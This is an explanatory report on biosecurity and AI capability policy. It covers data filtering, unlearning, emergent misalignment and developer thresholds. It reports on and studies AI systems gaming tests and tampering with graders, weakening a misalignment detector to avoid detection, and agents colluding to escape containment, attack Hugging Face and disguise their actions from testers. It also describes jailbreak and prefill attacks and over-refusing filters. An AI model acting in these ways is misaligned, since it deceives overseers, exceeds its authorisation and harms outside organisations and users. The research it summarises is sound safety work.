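A developer can also try to keep a whole biological AI tool out of circulation. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested whether coding agents, AI models that write and run programs, could rebuild such tools from a description.

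Four agents tried to rebuild the tool with training data, 12 hours on one modest chip and no internet access. In half of the attempts the agent got only the abstract of the paper describing the tool, and in the other half it got the full paper. Its score was the rebuilt tool's performance on one measure, as a percentage of the original's.

The results depended on the tool:

- **A closed-source tool that designs molecules.** All four agents roughly matched it, with average scores between 99.2% and 101.6%, at a cost of about $13 per attempt.
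- **ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape.** Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and 101.0% with the abstract alone. The average across all four agents was 92.2% with the paper and 84.5% without it. An attempt cost about $19.
- **RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures.** No agent clearly succeeded, at about $31 per attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, but only by returning known structures from a lookup table. The best attempt by Opus 5 reached 60%, and its proteins almost all lacked a structural feature that is common in nature.

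The agents may have failed on RFdiffusion3 mainly because of the time limit. When the researchers ran the tool's own published training code for 12 hours on the same chip, it scored zero.

The successes have weaknesses too. For the closed-source tool, the score only measured whether the molecules were chemically valid, which is an easy standard to meet. ProteinMPNN is public and widely copied, so the agents may have remembered parts of it. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of remembering in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, compared with three of 24 for the closed-source tool. In each case the agents rebuilt only one function of the tool.

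The experiment also did not test withholding training data from any agent, which is the condition that matters most for keeping a tool ignorant or unavailable. Withholding the full paper made only a modest difference to ProteinMPNN and no detectable difference to the other tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that keeping code private does not ensure control over what a tool can do, and that controls on data deserve more study.

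### Skill, data and a higher price

An attacker who wants to retrain an ignorant model needs computing power, data and skill. Computing power is cheap, so the protection has to come mostly from attackers lacking the data or the skill.

Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model at all. Coding agents are reducing the skill needed, however, and Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could help people modify biological models or build harmful ones. An agent can refuse, as Claude Fable 5 did when Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include it in their tests. But two of the four agents that went ahead were open-weight models, and users can remove refusals from those.

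Restricting access to data looks more promising. More than 100 researchers have proposed doing this for a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). One of them, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, points out that some developers already leave viruses out of their training data, but that others could fine-tune the models on that data while it remains public. The protein models' performance on a viral family depended mostly on data from that family, which gives the proposal some support. The restriction can't do much about sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded, so its value depends on how much dangerous detail scientists have yet to discover.

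Better training methods could also make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) remove unwanted documents from the training data as usual, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they train the model for one step in the opposite direction on some of these documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

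| Parameters | Text needed after filtering alone (tokens) | Text needed after DETER (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with model size, but the absolute numbers are tiny. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, running 2.09 million tokens through the largest model would cost about four cents, compared with a fifth of a cent after filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi say that these budgets are small, at 0.010% of the text used in pretraining. The method did little damage to general performance, although the models got somewhat worse at biology.

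Relearning to predict medical text is also easier than relearning medicine, because a model can improve a lot by picking up the style. The results on medical questions are more encouraging, since the largest DETER model still scored lower than the filtered one after about eight times as much fine-tuning. If the method also multiplied the $50 cost for *Deep Ignorance* by 20, an attacker would pay $1,000. No experiment has shown that it would, and $1,000 is still not much for a serious attacker.

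Steph Guerra, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), calls tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but says it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve them. She adds that closed models can be tampered with too.

### Whom ignorance stops

Keeping a model ignorant works best against a person who asks it questions without modifying it and can't judge which documents would supply the missing knowledge. If the model is closed and its developer also controls what it can look up, this protection could last for as long as the developer keeps the weights secure, or until a more capable version can work out the answers.

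A model's ignorance is much less of an obstacle to a team with some machine learning experience and a suitable collection of data. The computing takes less than a day in every experiment above, so the delay is roughly the time it takes to assemble the data. That may be days for viral protein sequences, which are mostly public, and months for practical knowledge scattered through thousands of papers. If the crucial measurements have never been published, the delay could last until someone leaks them or repeats the experiments.

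If the model is open-weight, the skilled team can also undo the filter for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it had the missing knowledge, and only one of them is able to retrain it. The filter still stops the other 999 if that person keeps the retrained model private. If that person uploads it, they can all download it for free.

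## Whether knowing how to do harm changes how a model behaves

If AI models are like Aristotle's doctor, whose desire or will decides how he uses his knowledge, then giving a model dangerous knowledge changes what it can do without changing its inclinations. The main reason to doubt this comparison is that a language model learns facts and habits from the same text. A news report about a fraud explains how the fraud worked and is also an example of how people behave, so training a model to predict the report could teach it both the method and the behavior.

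### Reading about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this fairly directly in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large collections of documents about a fictional Claude, which often reward hacks in one collection and never does in the other. Both collections discuss reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains a demonstration of it. The researchers then trained several pretrained models further on one collection or the other, and gave them tasks that invited cheating.

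These are the shares of responses that contained reward hacking:

| Model | Before | After reading that Claude cheats | After reading that Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the main series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, a separate model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

After some simple extra training, the Haiku model that had read about a cheating Claude was also more likely to try to tamper with the code that graded its programs, a much rarer and more serious behaviour. It tried in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary Haiku model. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and none of the other models succeeded.

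Knowledge of reward hacking can't explain these differences, because the models learned about it from both collections and the rates moved in opposite directions. The collections differed in their claims about what Claude does, and the models seem to have treated those claims partly as a description of how they themselves should act.

The effect was not very robust. The documents about a cheating Claude didn't raise the rate in one of the larger models, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. More realistic post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) removed nearly all of the increase in deception and tampering and left only small differences in milder cheating. But in another experiment, the researchers gave some models ordinary assistant training and then trained them in a setting that rewarded cheating. Models that had been trained on the documents about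 a cheating Claude came to reason about rewards much more often than the others. Documents may therefore influence how a model responds to later training even when tests no longer show a difference.

Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Each model trained on its collection three times, and even the smaller collection had 92 million tokens, so the subject took up far more of this training than it would in training on ordinary text. The tests also counted some fairly harmless things as reward hacking, such as needlessly complicated language.

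### Stories about misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary writing about AI, including science fiction and AI safety research, makes models behave worse. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was based on the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the training text, discarding about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on everything the first was, plus invented documents that made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions choose a harmful action, while in the other's they choose a good one.

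The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. One was misaligned and would serve many different goals, for instance by helping the AI avoid being shut down. Some scenarios resembled ones in the invented documents and others did not.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
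|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data improved behavior, so what a model is taught about AI seems to affect its choices. But the best-behaved model was trained on all the same discouraging material as the first one, plus many stories in which an AI considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it. Those stories also teach a model about harmful options. Adding good examples therefore improved behavior much more than leaving out bad ones.

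The evidence that extra stories about misaligned AI do harm is weaker. They raised the rate by six percentage points on scenarios that resembled the stories, but did not raise it on the others. Choosing at random would give a score of 50%, so the first two models' scores in the first column show almost no preference.

The benefit of the good examples persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers also got most of the benefit by adding such documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

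These models are small and were each trained only once, and choosing the right option in a two-sentence scenario is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of training on facts that could help someone make a weapon. A paper on how a virus infects cells usually contains no AI characters, and neither experiment gives a reason to think that training a model on it would make the model more likely to try to harm anyone.

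### Being trained to do something bad

Training a model to misbehave can have a much larger effect than training it on descriptions of misbehaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

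The most useful comparison changed only the context. In another set of examples, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the model provided it. Training on these examples did not have the same effect. Both models learned to write insecure code, so the skill alone can't have caused the change. Apparently the change happened because the model was deceiving someone in the first set of examples.

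Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different subjects. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. Training on each of the three subjects produced some answers that showed emergent misalignment. They counted an answer only if it was unrelated to the training subject and a judge model rated it as both misaligned and coherent.

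The effect varies between models and between questions, however. According to earlier work that Orgad and colleagues cite, training on insecure code causes the effect in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families only in versions specialised for programming. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it varies a lot between questions. They could partly predict how misaligned an answer would be from the model's internal activity on the question before fine-tuning, so the result depends on what the model was already like.

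Learning to cheat can have the same effect on a model as bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a study in which models learned to reward hack, or cheat for a higher score, during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a score for each attempt. The models then misbehaved in other ways too. The Decoder reports that in one case the model produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment than it should have, probably to avoid detection. Anthropic's usual corrective training made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming.

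A one-line change to the instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers think a model learns in pretraining that cheating goes together with other bad conduct, so later training that teaches it to cheat leads it to adopt the other bad conduct too, unless something breaks the association.

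If that is right, reading that cheats are usually dishonest doesn't make a model dishonest, but it affects what the model becomes when someone rewards it for cheating. Tice and colleagues tested whether reading many stories about well-behaved AI would prevent this, and found no protection against emergent misalignment.

### Removing harmful answers from a trained model

If knowledge and harmful behaviour were the same thing inside a model, nobody could remove one and leave the other. Orgad and colleagues tested this by deleting individual parameters. They first got past each model's refusals and collected its harmful answers. They then estimated how much each parameter contributed to those answers. If *w* is a parameter and *L* measures how unlikely the model finds the harmful answer, setting *w* to zero changes *L* by roughly

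*−w × (the change in L per unit increase in w).*

Suppose *w* is 2, and *L* falls by 0.3 for each unit that *w* increases. Deleting the parameter would raise *L* by about 0.6, making the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues ranked the parameters this way, spared those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and deleted the highest-ranked of the rest. They needed to delete only five to ten parameters per million, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

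After researchers deleted parameters they had identified from harmful answers, they tested Llama 3.1 8B with an attack that makes the model start its reply as if it had already agreed to help. Its average harmfulness score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. It could still answer 64% of general knowledge questions, compared with 68% before. It could also still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though its explanations were slightly worse. Deleting parameters identified from one kind of harmful answer, such as malware, also made the models worse at producing other kinds, such as hate speech.

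The same procedure didn't separate factual knowledge from the ability to write harmful answers. When the researchers applied it to the parameters most important for general knowledge, the models lost both at about the same rate. Dangerous facts may still be possible to remove, since the questions covered general trivia, which a model probably stores in many different places, and filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem. But someone who wants a trained model to stop giving harmful answers may not have to remove its knowledge.

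There are several reasons not to rely on this yet:

- **Stronger attacks still partly work.** When the attacker had also disabled refusals, Llama's harmfulness score on a separate set of requests fell only from 0.67 to 0.35.
- **The change is easy to undo.** Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples brought back much of the ability, although some of the new answers had the form of a harmful answer and little useful content.
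- **Some harmless answers disappear too.** The altered Llama refused 70% of innocent questions about finance, up from 2%.

The separation also seems to result largely from training. Orgad and colleagues tested successive versions of one model, OLMo 3, with an attack that disabled refusals. When they allowed a loss of up to ten points in general knowledge, deletion reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the version trained only to imitate good answers, and by 94.1% in the next version, which was also trained to prefer good answers to bad ones. They can't say for certain that the preference training caused the difference.

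They also found a small set of parameters that contributes to emergent misalignment. Deleting this set before fine-tuning made the misalignment less common, but deleting the parameters for harmful answers did not. So a model's ability to help a malicious user and its tendency to misbehave without being asked may depend on different parameters, and removing one won't necessarily remove the other.

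### When bad examples help

Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on text without toxic language produced less of it but were also worse at identifying it. Being worse at identifying toxic language is a serious disadvantage in a model that a developer wants to use to moderate an online forum.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic at first. But toxicity was also easier to distinguish from other things in their internal activity, which made it easier to steer them away from toxic output. After steering, models trained on text that was up to roughly a tenth 4chan were less toxic than models trained on clean text.

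The work on stories about AI provides weak evidence of the same effect. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think the extra examples may have made the behaviour easier for later training to correct. However, they hadn't set out to test this. When they added such stories at a later stage, the resulting increase in misalignment could persist after post-training.

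It's unclear how far this applies to weapons. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions well, so a model doesn't always need detailed knowledge of a subject to recognise it. A model can know that nerve agents kill people, and that it should not help anyone make them, without knowing how to make one. The case for keeping discussion of harm in the training text is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping instructions.

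### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark where each task is to use a software flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. They were trying to get a passing score and had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had got the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's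 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer did not check this, so none of this improved the agents' scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. Over the following week they gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were not affected.

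This took a lot of skill. The agents found and combined several previously unreported flaws in software from more than one company. The main model was unreleased and about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents most involved used an unusually large amount of reasoning. The agents also shared discoveries, which METR says let them achieve results that no single agent could have.

There is no sign that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face, though some deceived the people testing them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. METR's later report makes it hard to believe Fortune's suggestion that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks,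 and in about 7% of the records METR evaluated, an agent at some point successfully disguised what it did.

METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

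### What the attack needed besides skill

A less skilled model would almost certainly have failed to break into Hugging Face. It might still have tried to cheat, but OpenAI's own barriers would have stopped it. This supports worrying about capabilities first. The incident gives much less support to keeping dangerous facts out of models, because the agents relied mostly on general programming skill.

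But the same skill would have done no harm if the agents had given up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of those were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. The agents had no good way to stop, so some tried increasingly risky things.

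Training probably made this worse. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common and had then been reinforced by the training. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the behavior. If it did, this case is more like the experiments in which models learned to misbehave than those in which they only read about misbehavior. The task also told the agents to attack software, which may have made attacking something else seem like a smaller step.

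Containment also failed. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who responded to a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, and the agents found new ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

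Some agents went ahead despite having doubts. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution." Another paused because it thought the action might cause unauthorised harm, and a different agent posted a message telling it to go, with a six-minute deadline. At least one agent that could read the same messages decided that the activity was malicious and took no part, so access to that information did not force an agent to join.

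A rough calculation shows why it is hard to say which of these causes mattered most. Suppose 100 agents try to escape from a test, and one success is enough because the agents share what they learn. If each attempt by a weak model has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one agent escapes is

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.*

If a hundred agents running a stronger model each make one independent attempt to escape, with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one escapes is over 99.99%. If better training means that only one of them tries, the chance falls to 10%. Reducing the model's skill so that each attempt is a hundred times less likely to succeed would have nearly the same effect. Better containment would also help by making each attempt less likely to succeed.

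Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude models had also broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had set the tests up wrongly, and one of the models released software that ran on 15 outside systems. As in the attack on Hugging Face, the models had the skill to attack real systems and were working on a test, but human error put those systems within reach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

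These incidents suggest that a highly skilled model can be dangerous even if it does not aim to do harm. The agents at OpenAI were only trying to pass a test. The incidents also suggest that measuring skill alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a model is. Two models that are equally able to break into computers would get the same score on a skill test, even if they differed greatly in how often they cheat, how soon they give up and whether they stop at a boundary they have noticed.

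## How developers and governments decide what models should know

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide how to handle a dangerous model by testing what it can do and comparing the results with a threshold, a written description of a capability that calls for stronger protection. They can change what the next model learns, but more often they limit what people can do with the current one.

### What the thresholds say

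OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of capability it tracks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. In substance, the current wording is:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then does |
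|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with basic relevant training to create known threats | Secure the weights, and have safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use connected equipment to make a regulated or new one without human help | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
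| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating whole operations against fairly well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The same as for High biology, plus safeguards against misalignment when staff use the model on a large scale |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
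| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep filters on dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and security for the weights |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response |

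Because its definition includes the word "counterfactual", the High level for biology depends on uplift. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic considers a well-funded team that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Comparing against a fixed date captures the combined effect of successive models, not just the latest increase. It doesn't show whether withholding a particular model would stop anyone, since an attacker today may have several to choose from.

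*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the current version, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and points out that models might help human attackers enormously before they automate anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* gives a looser reading, under which a model also counts as High if it can meaningfully assist people with complex, stealthy intrusions. This answers much of the objection, but a model could then be High on one reading and not on the other.

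All six descriptions concern ability. A model can cross any of them without having misbehaved, and without anyone having tried to misuse it.

### Acting on capability alone

OpenAI acted on ability alone in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests of Astra, an unreleased model, meant the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not say it had done anything else wrong. The company still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

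This is almost purely capability-hazard reasoning. OpenAI considers propensities and safeguards at the next step, when it estimates how likely severe harm would be once the model is in use. Under Anthropic's policy, evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage can similarly be part of an argument that it is safe enough.

The instruction to halt development had less effect than it might seem. OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met its new requirements. The framework arguably allowed this, because the company had not yet concluded that the model was Critical. It reached that conclusion in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and released the model and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. A developer has to halt only until it has specified safeguards that it considers adequate, so one that can do this quickly may hardly have to stop.

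A few weeks later, propensity did stop a release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it rates that model as Critical in cybersecurity.

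A model's propensity to cause harm can also fall as its capability rises. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, where the only way to solve most tasks was to break out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic also calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. A threshold based on skill alone would rate it as more dangerous, without accounting for its improved behavior. But Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

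### Leaving material out of training

A developer has to decide what to filter out of a model's training data before it knows how capable the model will be. Capability thresholds apply to models that have already been trained. If a model crosses one, the developer can filter the data for its next model, but filtering the current model's data would mean training the model again from scratch.

Developers have used filtering most visibly for models whose weights they meant to release. OpenAI removed some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models it released in August 2025. It then fine-tuned the larger one as an attacker might, to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of OpenAI's High capability threshold in both.

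Testing an open-weight model after fine-tuning it, as OpenAI did, is much better than counting how often the released version refuses. The test doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because a weak enough model would fail even without one. The result also covers only the fine-tuning OpenAI tried, and somebody with better data or a later method might get further.

In biology, EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences, and sequences from agents and toxins on the US government's list of dangerous ones, from the training data for the small, open version of its protein model, ESM3. It kept the larger versions on its own servers. The developers of Evo 2 also left out many viruses, but other researchers could cheaply train the model to predict those viruses' sequences.

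Both choices make some sense, because a filter is one of the few protections that remain after release. But they make the models less useful to people designing vaccines against those viruses.

### Holding back a skill

A developer can also leave the documents in the training data and give the model less practice at a dangerous skill. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had experimented with selectively reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity capabilities during training. According to press reports, the company also left cybersecurity training out of Claude Opus 5.

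Opus 5 is clearly weaker at attacking software than Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. It's hard to say how much of this gap comes from the training, since Mythos 5.1 is also more capable in general. A fair test would compare two versions of Opus 5, with and without the training.

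In return, users got fewer interruptions, because a developer can interrupt people less often when its model can do less damage. According to the card, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

General progress may make this approach less effective. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software flaws that others had already published, and Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5 in the weaker series, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, about nine tenths as many. However, finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws.

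### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic began selling the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, at first through Project Glasswing. When a request triggered a safeguard on Fable 5, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests that triggered safeguards would be harmless.

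Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September with the same arrangement. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the shared model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Ordinary users could ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but filters blocked a range of riskier requests. Anthropic admitted that the filters would also block some harmless requests, and explained that the model's greater skill called for a wider safety margin.

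Anthropic released version 5.2 of its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models in November. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. The reduction was about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, where Fable still blocks most research tasks.

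Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, and if people made similar requests before and after the change, Fable 5.1 could safely have answered more than half of the requests it blocked. That is a substantial loss to users, and nobody seems to have measured it before the filters improved.

### Access for a vetted few

OpenAI offers its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, under one name but with different limits for different users. The widely offered version refuses advanced requests about attacking software. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

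OpenAI narrowed this further in November. According to the new system card, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned at launch to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for people it had approved separately for a programme called Daybreak Red. Approval covers a particular subject and use, and OpenAI still monitors these users and restricts the riskiest help.

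GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion, Sol, reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI says it has begun working through four representative scenarios to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology. Its framework would require a halt at that level unless adequate safeguards are ready, so preparing early makes a halt less likely.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. These reviews let the company stop a model at a point where a skill test alone would not stop it.

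### Public rules

Governments have mostly built on what companies were already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its examples of safety measures include filtering training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. Because these are only examples, a developer can follow the code without filtering its training data. Signatories must, however, define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and they may also consider what it tends to do.

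The documents a company writes to comply with the law can differ from those it uses to make its own decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European law, while the company still uses its *Preparedness Framework* for the most serious risks. The two frameworks may define a catastrophe differently.

Some researchers want rules about the data instead. In 2026, more than 100 of them backed a proposal to sort biological data into five biosecurity data levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Nearly all data would be at the lowest level and stay open to everyone. Users would face stricter checks at each higher level, and the strictest would apply to new data that could teach a model what makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease.

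A data level applies before training and to everyone who might train a model, so it could constrain a developer that has no thresholds, which a company's own policy can't do. But somebody would have to decide the level of each new dataset, and scientists may not know what they can learn from it until they have analysed it.

In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared version of the companies' approach, with common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

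OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A model that always gave that token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures from different companies are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

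Perplexity would also say almost nothing about dangerous knowledge. Suppose that 0.1% of the test text is about making pathogens more dangerous, and that filtering doubles a model's perplexity on that part and changes nothing else. Overall perplexity would be multiplied by

*2^0.001 ≈ 1.0007,*

an increase of 0.07%. The limits would treat the filtered and unfiltered models as the same.

### A worked decision

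None of these policies calculates whether a particular restriction is worth having, but the formula for extra expected harm can show what such a calculation would involve. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year, a new model would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, and each success does $10 billion of damage. The extra expected harm is

*10 × (0.004 − 0.001) × $10 billion = $300 million a year.*

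The developer is considering two measures. Safeguards such as refusals and account bans would prevent 90% of that harm, and would cost legitimate users $20 million a year in help they don't get. Filtering the training data would prevent two thirds of it and cost users $50 million. If the two work independently, using both leaves a tenth of a third of the harm. These are the totals in millions of dollars a year, with the remaining harm first and the cost to users second:

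| Choice | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 + 0 = 300 | 300 + 0 = 300 |
| Safeguards | 30 + 20 = 50 | 300 + 20 = 320 |
| Filtering | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Both | 10 + 70 = 80 | 100 + 70 = 170 |

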